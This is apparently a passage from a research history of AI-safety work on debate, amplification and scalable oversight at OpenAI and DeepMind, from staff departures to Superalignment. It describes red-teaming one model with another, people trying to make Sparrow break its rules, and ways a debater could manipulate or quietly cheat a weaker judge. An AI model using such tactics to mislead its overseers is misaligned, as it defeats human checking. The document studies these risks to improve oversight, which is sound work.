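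The announcement did not name the "handful of OpenAI colleagues" who were joining Amodei in a new project. Chris Olah and Jack Clark, the policy director, said publicly that they were also leaving. According to their LinkedIn profiles, Amodei's sister Daniela, the vice president for safety and policy, left in December and Askell left in February. Christiano left at the end of January.

The table covers the people closest to debate and amplification, the executives above them, and the members of the Reflection team at the end of 2020.

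| Person | Part in the work | Left OpenAI | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | First author on debate; led the Reflection team | Probably late 2019 | DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei | Co-author on debate and amplification | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Oversaw the safety and policy teams | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Helped design the first debate experiments; led interpretability | Around the end of 2020 | Anthropic |
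| Paul Christiano | Originated amplification; led the Reflection team after Irving | End of January 2021 | Alignment Research Center |
| Amanda Askell | Planned debate experiments with people | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Beth Barnes | Ran the debate experiments | After December 2020 | METR, which evaluates AI models (by 2024) |
| Daniel Ziegler | Reflection team | By August 2022 | Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
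| Nisan Stiennon | Reflection team | By August 2022 | Unclear |
| Long Ouyang | Reflection team; worked on the physics debates | Still there in August 2022 | |
| Jeff Wu | Reflection team | Still there in August 2022 | |
| Ryan Lowe | Reflection team | Between August 2022 and May 2024 | Unclear |
| Chelsea Voss | Reflection team | Still there in November 2023 | |

Anthropic's founders seem to have come more from the other parts of Irving's 2019 chart than from Reflection. Olah had led interpretability, the work of the Clarity subteam. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a consultant to OpenAI, had worked on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with its size and training. This work was close to the Foresight subteam's question. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Clark and Askell came from policy. Askell and the Amodeis knew debate well, but the people who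 had worked on it most recently did not go with them.

Jan Leike, one of Christiano's co-authors on RLHF, joined OpenAI from DeepMind at about the time Christiano left, and took over his team. Within about two years, Barnes and Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, and Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

### The count of four out of seven

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from August 2022, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton disputed the claim that most of the people working on alignment at OpenAI had left for Anthropic. At the end of 2020, the main alignment group outside interpretability was the Reflection team, since renamed the Alignment team. When Hilton wrote, four of its seven members were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic.

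Hilton did not name the seven, but said that the 2020 summarization paper listed them. Two of its nine authors, Dario Amodei and Alec Radford, were not on the team, which leaves Christiano, Lowe, Ouyang, Stiennon, Voss, Wu and Ziegler. Ouyang and Wu were still publishing from OpenAI in 2022. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) lists Lowe among departed safety researchers, and the others on that list had left in the previous six months. Voss was still at OpenAI in November 2023, and publicly defended its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman against criticism from Irving. These four stayed, so the three who had left by August 2022 were Christiano, Stiennon and Ziegler.

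Nobody in the discussion under the post showed that the count was wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it was literally true but misleading. He said he might be totally wrong, but his understanding was that many people who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety worked in other roles, including engineering, and had disagreed with the company's leaders about safety and other priorities. By his account, a substantial number of them went to Anthropic, and others went to Redwood Research or, like Christiano, did something of their own.

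Howie Lempel, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also accepted the number and asked how weighting it by seniority would change it. The team had lost its leader. Daniela Amodei, who had overseen the team, and Dario Amodei, who had helped direct it and co-written the summarization paper, both went to Anthropic, though neither counted as a member. Tom Henighan, who worked on technical safety in another team, and Olah also went there. Lempel relied partly on LinkedIn profiles and warned that he had no inside knowledge of the company. He had tracked new arrivals less carefully than departures, though he did mention Leike.

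A better reason to be careful with a head count is that a line of research can end when its leader goes, even if much of the team stays. Hilton agreed in his post that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's former team were still there, but most now worked on something else.

The proportion who left also depends on which group is counted. By the end of January 2021, everyone who wrote the debate and amplification papers had left OpenAI. Of the four people who ran the physics debates in 2019, Irving and Christiano had left, while Barnes and Ouyang stayed for the time being. Barnes had done more of the recent work on debate than almost anyone, and she is not among Hilton's seven. Most of the seven had worked together on summarization from human feedback, so the fact that four of them stayed is good evidence about the future of RLHF at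 OpenAI but little evidence about the future of debate.

Hilton has qualified the post several times. Soon after publishing it, he added that the count was not meant to fully describe the split, which was more complicated than he could explain there. In December 2023 he wrote that his main regret was mentioning Anthropic. He had wanted to show that OpenAI had maintained its capacity for alignment research, and thought he should have done so without the comparison. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims about OpenAI were no longer true and that he no longer held many of the opinions he had expressed. He also warned that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

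Hilton has not withdrawn the number, and the seven names are consistent with it. His later warnings apply more to the reassuring parts of the post, such as his opinion that OpenAI's alignment work was "much more than just a token effort". He disclosed at the time that Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft.

### The reasons they gave

OpenAI's announcement gave one reason for Amodei's departure: he and his colleagues had told the company that their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". That year OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, a service that gave outside developers access to its models. Amodei told staff he was proud of their work and that they shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. Altman, the chief executive, said the company's focus on research, especially on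 safety, had never been stronger.

In April 2021 Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He had always expected to go back to theory, and would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge of a team. But he said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left around the same time as the others. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less to gain by staying. The departures had also caused a reorganisation of the safety work, which seemed a good time to hand his team to someone else, though he wondered whether this was a rationalization.

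Christiano gave TIME much the same account in 2023. His wish to return to theory was the biggest reason he left, and his colleagues' move to Anthropic affected the timing. He had also thought a little about policy, where he saw value in having people who would not be seen as partisans of a laboratory. The two accounts were given two years apart and agree, which makes them more credible. They also suggest that Irving's departure kept Christiano at OpenAI for longer, while Amodei's made it easier for him to go.

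Irving's reasons for leaving in 2019 are less clear. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled a disagreement with Amodei, sketched on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalize it when scaled up. Irving thought that something would change when models passed human level, and that nobody could tell from weaker models' data whether it would change for the better. He did not say that this was why he left, but it shows that two of the three inventors of debate already disagreed about how far to trust a model once people could no longer check it.

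In the discussion of Hilton's post, a former employee gave a less friendly account of the split. They wrote that plenty of people focused on safety had objected to decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was ultimately related to many departures, though not directly to their own. This account is closer to Habryka's than to OpenAI's. The former employee didn't specify the decisions or the people, or mention debate or amplification.

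Non-disparagement agreements may partly explain why the public statements were so polite. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes how, since at least 2017, the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. In later years, anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. Kelsey Piper, whose reporting on the agreements led OpenAI to release many former employees from them in 2024, wrote in the same discussion that Anthropic's leaders had "likely" signed mutual versions, which would also have stopped OpenAI from criticizing them.

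Such an agreement makes silence hard to interpret, but it probably explains less of that silence than it might seem to. Irving said he had never been under one. Barnes had signed, and OpenAI later told her informally that it would release her. She said she had never made a decision out of fear of the financial penalty, and that in her experience other things discouraged criticism more, such as ordinary confidentiality, wanting to keep working with a laboratory, and wanting to be seen as a neutral expert. All of these would have applied to the people who left in 2020 and 2021, whatever they had signed.

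### Whether OpenAI decided to end the work

None of these accounts describes a decision by OpenAI to end debate or amplification, and the December 2020 announcement mentions neither method. OpenAI put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, and she described an approach of learning about safety by carefully using models in products. That could suggest less interest in methods meant for systems far more capable than GPT-3, although OpenAI also promised in the announcement that research would continue independently of its immediate product goals.

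Christiano's comments four months later also count against a sudden cancellation. He reported that his old team still existed under Leike, that there were now similar efforts elsewhere in the company, and that from the outside he felt fairly enthusiastic about them. The work he had in mind, though, was applying the best available methods to the most advanced models of the day, which a team could do without running another debate. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to get that kind of work started, and he left to do theory.

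This is weak evidence that nobody made a decision. Companies seldom announce that they have stopped a line of research, and a manager can end one by not replacing someone who leaves. The people who knew most about it had also left by early 2021 or had reasons to be discreet.

It is also possible that nobody decided to drop debate. Hilton wrote in 2022 that OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely left particular research directions to the researchers. If that was already true in early 2021, debate could have lapsed simply because no researcher at OpenAI wanted to pursue it. Barnes and Christiano already expected theory or machine-learning experiments to be more useful than human experiments for part of the remaining work, so the human experiments might have wound down in 2021 even if everyone had stayed.

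## DeepMind with Irving and after him

Irving took his work on debate to DeepMind. "I'm still doing that stuff," he told Filan in 2022. By then he led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, which worked on getting very capable AI systems to do what people want even when it is hard for people to know what they want. DeepMind also had an Alignment team that ran many small projects, while Scalable Alignment ran fewer and tried them on the company's strongest models.

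Irving had not yet built a working debate system. He said that full debates over many rounds would take a while longer, and that the team had tried only small pieces and published none of them. He was first assembling the parts that debate needed, which were models good enough at language to follow an argument, evidence for the judge to check, and a way for the judge to ask questions. Four projects between 2020 and 2022 were meant to supply these parts: the language model Gopher, a study in which one model attacked another, and two systems called GopherCite and Sparrow.

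### How DeepMind came to build language models

DeepMind had little interest in large language models when Irving arrived. Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked at OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, he recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about artificial general intelligence mostly believed it would need a body of some kind, so they trained agents in simulated worlds. The only language research he remembers there in 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like environments.

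Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thought that language was of limited value without experience of the world to give the words meaning. Irving argued that people have had that experience and written it down. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving made the case to his new colleagues by reproducing a paper he had written at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough". He also knew, but could not say outright, that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance".

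In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. It had 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) calls safety a central motivation. It argues that people need to be able to discuss subtle cases with a machine if they want it to behave well in them. Debate and amplification both use language to break a task into pieces that people can supervise, so both need models that can follow human reasoning.

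The paper lists Irving first among the contributors to the section that makes this argument, so the section is better evidence of why Irving wanted Gopher than of why DeepMind paid for it.

Ngo thinks that researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI development in the name of alignment, and that many of their safety arguments were rationalizations for things they wanted to do anyway. He adds that Sparrow, which Irving led after others took over the work of scaling Gopher, was important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Irving had conceded to Filan that a method that gets powerful behaviour out of weak human feedback also makes AI more capable, and that his work risked bringing general AI closer. He accepted that risk because he wanted people's understanding of AI systems to keep pace with the systems.

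Ngo saw some of these events himself, and his account fits Mallaby's. But both wrote after language models had come to dominate the field, when it is tempting to look for the person who predicted this. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, which would have given DeepMind a strong reason to build a large language model even without Irving. He probably affected when DeepMind started more than whether it would. He brought both knowledge of how to build language models and a plan for overseeing them, and DeepMind used the knowledge much sooner than the plan.

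### One model attacks another

Debaters have to be good at finding each other's mistakes. Perez, Huang and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) by using Gopher to attack itself.

1. One copy of Gopher writes questions.
2. Another copy, which the researchers have prompted to act as a chatbot, answers them.
3. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive replies, picks out the failures.

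The researchers first had the attacker continue the words "List of questions to ask someone". This produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the classifier rated the reply as more likely to be offensive. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. However, the training did little to encourage variety, and 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

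Irving told Filan that this was a first, very primitive example of the self-play in debate. The chatbot did not learn to defend itself, and no judge heard both sides. The method also depended on the classifier. People could check the cases it flagged, so false alarms mattered little, but any failure it missed would stay hidden. The attacker relied on one word, and debate could fail in a similar way, because a debater trained against a fixed judge could settle on whatever argument that judge is worst at resisting.

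### Evidence that a judge can check

Gopher could give wrong answers with great confidence. In one conversation it named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open, which Emma Raducanu won, and gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2, when it is 0. When asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers so far, it replied that it was not.

This is a problem for debate because a debate has to end in a statement the judge can check without further argument. If the debaters could use only facts everybody knows, they could settle few interesting questions. Irving told Filan that GopherCite was meant to widen the range of facts a debate could end on.

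In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. The resulting model, GopherCite, sent the question to Google Search and drafted several answers, each based on one of the pages it found. A reward model scored the drafts, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The software forced the model to copy its quotations word for word. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

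GopherCite passed both tests 80% of the time on a filtered set of factual questions, most of which had short answers, and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of the questions with the lowest reward model scores, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

These figures measure whether a quotation supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. Menick and colleagues also tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models. One version passed the raters' two tests 59.3% of the time, but only 22.2% of its answers were both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been harder to support, because few people have written that Red Bull does not make anyone grow wings.

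Menick and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy for some of these weaknesses. A model might quote one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it, and an opponent could then quote the others. Debate could also help with claims that no short quotation can establish, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. The judge could accept the claim if an opponent with an incentive to find a counterexample failed to produce one. But they thought statistical claims would need stronger rules. Their example was that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam", which is hard to settle by debate for the same reason as the average height of the world's population.

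Filan also objected that GopherCite produced its answer before its quotation, so the training seemed to reward it for making up a convincing justification. Irving agreed that one quotation would never be enough. The plan was to allow several and to let an opponent respond with others. He hoped that research on the inner workings of models would help settle the separate question of whether the quotation was the model's real reason for the answer.

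### A judge who can talk

Sparrow extended the use of evidence to conversations. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a successor to Gopher that was a quarter of the size but performed better (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They used RLHF to train Sparrow to give helpful answers, search the web when it needed evidence, and follow 23 rules, including bans on making threats and offering financial advice.

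In one task, people chose the best of several replies, and in another they tried to talk Sparrow into breaking a single rule they had been given. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of feedback and used both to improve Sparrow. In the final tests, raters judged 78% of the factual replies that came with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

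The narrow rules also made the raters more consistent. Agreement was 0.53 when the researchers combined raters' verdicts on the specific rules against harm, and 0.37 when raters judged one general rule against harmful statements, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is a modest success for an idea close to task decomposition, although people, rather than a model, split the question into rules.

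Sparrow was no better than earlier versions at following the rules against stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, but they also suspected that Sparrow was finding web pages that made bad replies look convincing. This is a risk even when judges can check a quotation, because they still have to decide whether to believe its source.

Sparrow did not debate, but Glaese and colleagues say they chose dialogue partly to gain experience and build tools for a later project, in which people would use dialogue to supervise AI systems. To show why such supervision is needed, they describe their own discussion of Sparrow's reply to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had explicitly avoided doing so, and the first agreed that the reply was good.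 A third then noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male", when it had no need to mention a gender. The researchers hoped that AI systems would eventually provide such corrections, including through debate.

They described the early evidence for this as mixed. In one experiment by other researchers, criticism written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. In another, showing people explanations did not make them more accurate.

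Irving expected the judge's part in the conversation to follow from the game's incentives, because a debater who thinks she is winning has a reason to ask the judge's opinion before the end, in case the judge has misunderstood something. Filan worried that this could help a debater learn how to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe with a malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor understanding of people. He wanted rules under which honesty would win even if both debaters knew the judge well.

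Judges' time is expensive, so Irving and Adam Gleave also tried to identify which human judgements were most worth collecting. A reward model's prediction may be uncertain because the model has not learned enough, in which case another judgement will help, or because people's answers are close to random, in which case it will help little. They trained several slightly different reward models and used the disagreement between the models to measure the first kind of uncertainty. The combined predictions gave sensible probabilities overall, but the disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors. Irving described the project to Filan as a partial negative result.

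### Doubly-efficient debate

None of these projects had two sides competing before a weaker judge, so none was new work on debate in the strict sense. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in November 2023, was clearly new work of this kind. It is theoretical and includes no experiments with language models.

The paper addresses a weakness in the 2018 theorem, in which the honest debater may need an exponential number of steps to work out the right reply. No real system could take that many steps on a long question, so the theorem is of little use for predicting whether a real honest debater would beat a real liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for rules that would let both the judge and the honest debater work efficiently, even if the liar had far more computing power than either.

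They treat a task as a step-by-step procedure that sometimes calls for a human judgement. A person could in principle supply every judgement, but there are too many. Suppose that the task is to go through 1,000 medical studies, decide whether each is sound, and count the sound ones. A simple version of the debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes out the whole procedure, including the verdict that she claims a person would give on each study.
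2. Bob picks one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

If Alice has followed the procedure honestly, every step is right, so Bob has nothing to attack, even with his extra computing power. If she has lied, an honest Bob can carry out the procedure himself and compare his steps with hers until he finds a difference. The honest side does little more work than the task requires, and the judge assesses one study instead of 1,000.

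The paper's more general result allows for disagreement between people by treating a human judgement as a probability. If 70% of people would call a study sound, Alice should claim a probability of 0.7, and the judge can test the claim by asking for several independent opinions. But this gives Alice a new way to cheat, because she can change the final answer by shifting many probabilities, each by too little for the judge to notice.

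The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the procedure is not too sensitive. If every human probability changes by at most some small amount ε, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kε, where K is a fixed number. The judge then has to detect only errors of about 1/K or more, which takes a number of opinions proportional to K², however long the procedure is. If K is 5, the judge needs the same multiple of 25 opinions whether there are 1,000 studies or a million. But if K grows in proportion to the number of studies, K² soon exceeds that number, and the procedure no longer reduces the judge's work.

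The 2023 result covers fewer problems than the 2018 result, but it makes more realistic assumptions about the honest debater. It requires a procedure that people would trust if they could carry it out, and that an honest AI system can carry out. This excludes judgments such as a doctor's hunch, which come with no such procedure.

The theorem also leaves the problem of obfuscated arguments largely unsolved. It guarantees the honest side a win only when that side can check every step, and in the 2020 factoring example Bob had no hope of searching all 1,024 blocks.

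### Google DeepMind without Irving

Irving left around the end of 2023 for the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. DeepMind had merged with another Google laboratory that year to form Google DeepMind. If DeepMind's work on debate had depended on Irving, there would probably have been little more of it after he left.

In July 2024, however, Google DeepMind researchers published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024), which reported a larger experiment on debate than any from Irving's time there. Brown-Cohen was an author, but Irving was not. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were also language models, some of them much weaker. The experiment covered nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images, and took roughly five million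 calls to the models.

The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which one model argued for an answer and the judge could question it. They also compared debate with having the judge answer without help.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Debate against a consultant assigned the right or wrong answer at random | Judges were more accurate with debate on every task |
| Debate against no help, when only the debaters could see the text in question | Judges were more accurate with debate |
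| Debate against no help on the other tasks | Mixed |
| Debate against a consultant, when the models chose which answer to defend | The wrong answer convinced judges less often in debate |
| Stronger debaters against weaker ones | Judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters |

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a consultant assigned an answer at random argues for the wrong one half the time, and the judge hears nobody on the other side. Comparing debate with a judge who gets no help is a harder test, and in that comparison debate clearly helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In those tasks they could quote from a text that the judge could not read, so part of their advantage was access to evidence. On the other tasks the debaters had to pass on better reasoning, which is closer to what debate would have to do with systems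 more capable than people.

Kenton and colleagues also prompted existing models to argue rather than training them to win debates, and every judge was a language model. The experiment therefore shows how well weak judges can use such arguments. It doesn't show whether rewarding a model for winning would make it more honest, or how people would judge the same debates, both of which the 2018 paper had left open.

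Google DeepMind continued to include debate in its plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues there, uses the term "amplified oversight" for the goal of judging a system's output as well as a person could if they understood all the system's reasons for it. The paper discusses debate as one way to get closer to that goal. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras kept working with Irving after he left, and the three published prover-estimator debate in 2025. By then, researchers at both DeepMind and Irving's new employer were working on debate, sometimes together.

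Amplified oversight also includes research that doesn't involve debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers studied how well people check the factual claims of AI systems. They found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI rater's confidence gave better results than using either alone. An AI assistant made the human raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence, similar to what GopherCite had shown its judges three years earlier.

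## OpenAI after the departures, 2021–2026

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he worked on RLHF and recursive reward modelling, according to Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team he took over from Christiano published a large test of task decomposition in 2021 and a study of one step of a debate in 2022. These papers are the best evidence that this work continued at OpenAI after the departures. But the team's plans increasingly followed Leike's own method instead of debate or amplification.

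### Recursive reward modelling

Leike's method assumes that judging a result is often easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, on which he was first author, gives the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. A person would need days to read and rate each draft, so the trainers first use ordinary human feedback to train assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar or following how a character develops. The person then rates the novels with the assistants' help. In general, people train a first agent, A₁, without help, and each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps them evaluate the next, Aₖ.

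Leike and his co-authors called this a form of iterated amplification, since a person working with the current model trains the next one. In Christiano's version, the next model imitates the answers that the person and the current model produce together, whereas in Leike's it is trained to get high ratings from them. Leike's model may therefore find answers that they could never have written, but also answers that merely fool them. Richard Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that Christiano's theoretical case for amplification relied heavily on imitation being safe, whereas OpenAI's papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

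The method also overlaps with debate. One assistant could propose a way to divide up the evaluation, and another could point out something the proposal left out. Leike and his co-authors did not know whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes by the next, and they described the method as a research direction that might fail.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The method worked like this:

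1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly a page and a half.)
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, so that it knows what has happened so far.
3. The program joins the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group. This leaves about 20 summaries.
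4. The program and the model repeat this, usually twice more, until one summary remains.

People wrote summaries for the model to imitate, and the team then applied RLHF at each level, as it had with Reddit posts. Raters judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which was either a passage from the book or a series of summaries from the level below, so nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

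For the final test, they chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They left out important details and often read like a list of events.

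Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model's summary, based only on the passage, described a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had run into the same problem with film reviews. Wu and colleagues also expected this problem with mystery novels, where the importance of a detail in an early chapter may become clear only at the end. They worried that the method would miss a resentment that builds up through hints too small to include in any chapter summary.

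Training on only the first branch of the tree, which covers the opening 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joins them, worked about as well as training on the whole tree. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. A model trained near the bottom could do the work higher up, which is encouraging for generalization. The results are less encouraging for amplification, which needs a model to keep improving as it learns from increasingly large combinations of its own work. Instead, mistakes at the lower levels added up, and the whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level.

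Wu and colleagues called their method a specific instance of iterated amplification, with a fixed way of splitting the task and training that starts from the smallest pieces. But it left out two important parts of the 2018 proposal. A program divided the books, so the experiment did not test whether people can find good subquestions, a question Christiano and colleagues had left open. The model also never learned to summarize a book in one step. It could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it had to work through the tree for every new book.

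The paper still counts as new work on amplification, because it tried the central idea on a real task with human judgement at every level. Its authorship also supports Hilton's point about continuity. Six of the seven authors (Wu, Ouyang, Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Ryan Lowe and Christiano) came from the Reflection team, and the seventh was Leike. But Christiano had left eight months before the paper appeared, and he and Leike are listed as managers of the project. The acknowledgements include Ben Mann, who had since co-founded Anthropic, for his help with the first dataset. So the project probably began before the departures, and finishing it is weaker evidence of commitment to amplification than starting it afterwards would have been.

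### One step of a debate

In the team's next paper on oversight, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to summarize what a text says about a given topic and to find faults in such summaries. Wu and Ouyang were the only authors from the Reflection team. William Saunders had come to OpenAI from Ought.

In one example, a story is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the setting given in the summary is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game setting, since the king is a Minecraft character. The model learned to write such critiques by imitating human-written ones.

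In the main experiment, people had to find as many faults as they could in a summary. Half of them could see eight critiques by the model. Some summaries came from the model, some came from people, and some contained a subtle flaw that a person had planted.

| Measure | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
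| Planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, people found about 50% more faults with help. A person who sees eight criticisms might accept bad ones, but the last row suggests this didn't happen much. Most of the extra faults were minor, though, and people saved no time. The task was also fairly easy, taking at most about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues had first tried helping people choose the better of two summaries, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance.

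They also asked whether a model can explain every fault it notices. They compared two ways for the model to choose between two of its own summaries. In the first, it estimated whether each summary contained a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was. The first method picked better summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The pattern was different on some artificial tasks such as addition, so it may depend on the kind of question. Debate depends on an opponent who can put a flaw into words, so a model that knows an answer is bad but can't say why would lose debates it ought to win. Barnes had the same worry about a physicist who senses that an approach is wrong.

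The paper's appendix contains the nearest thing to a debate experiment that OpenAI published in these years. In the simplest two-step debate, one model gives an answer and another criticizes it, and the judge accepts the answer only if the criticism fails. Saunders and colleagues did not train models this way. They tested how good the training signal would be by using it to tell honest summaries from misleading ones:

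1. The model writes several critiques of a summary.
2. A learned score estimates how helpful a person would find each critique.
3. The highest score counts against the summary.
4. The summary with less against it wins.

This worked better as the model wrote more critiques, but it levelled off below a much simpler method, in which the model estimated the chance that a person would find a fault in the summary. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a naive two-step debate would probably work less well than RLHF on this task. They did not think this ruled debate out, because the helpfulness score may have favoured petty criticisms over serious ones, and debate should have more of an advantage on tasks where people's direct judgements are systematically wrong.

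They still concluded from it that debate needs a reliable automatic judge of criticisms from the start. In recursive reward modelling, a person can read several imperfect criticisms, ignore the bad ones and then rate the answer, so the method can show some benefit much sooner. They proposed next to train the model on ratings that people had given with the critiques' help, and later to train critics of the critics. This gives a technical reason, unrelated to management, for debate's decline at OpenAI. But the evidence is only one experiment on one easy task, and the team's manager had favoured recursive reward modelling since 2018.

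The same researchers also worked on projects much closer to a product. Ngo recalls that Hilton, Wu and Saunders all worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the web. Its supporters argued that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. By Ngo's account, WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In August 2022, Hilton estimated in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that about 30 of the company's researchers worked on alignment and about 100 on making models more capable. He divided the alignment work into practical research on current models and "scalable alignment" for models beyond human supervision, and said that the teams worked closely together.

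### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team a four-year goal of working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Most of the existing alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

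Leike's earlier team aimed to train AI systems with human feedback, to train them to help people evaluate, and to train them to do alignment research. The third aim became the new team's main goal. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then have many copies of it work on the rest of the problem. Scalable oversight was now mainly a way to check the automated researcher's work. Leike had thought time was short well before this, since Ngo remembers him arguing at DeepMind in 2019 that human-level AI might be about six years away.

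Management explicitly decided to back work on oversight when it set up the team. It gave the work one of the company's most senior researchers and promised it computing power, but did not commit OpenAI to debate or amplification.

The promise was vague. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far "over the next four years". An anonymous source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until the fourth year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, also anonymous, said that it never got anything close to 20%. It had to rely on the company's ordinary budget for computing power, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. A shortage would have most hurt experiments on the largest models. It would have had little effect on debates between people, which OpenAI had stopped running by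 then.

The team's best-known paper took a different approach from both 2018 methods. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, including Wu, Leike and Sutskever, used a weak model in place of a human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, and with a training rule that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It was much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

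Burns and colleagues studied how much a strong model could learn despite its supervisor's mistakes, whereas debate and amplification try to improve the supervisor. Irving and Amodei had disagreed years earlier about a similar question, how far to trust such generalization. The work also resembles the second of the two ways Barnes and Christiano had suggested to get around obfuscated arguments, though its method is quite different from learning the prior.

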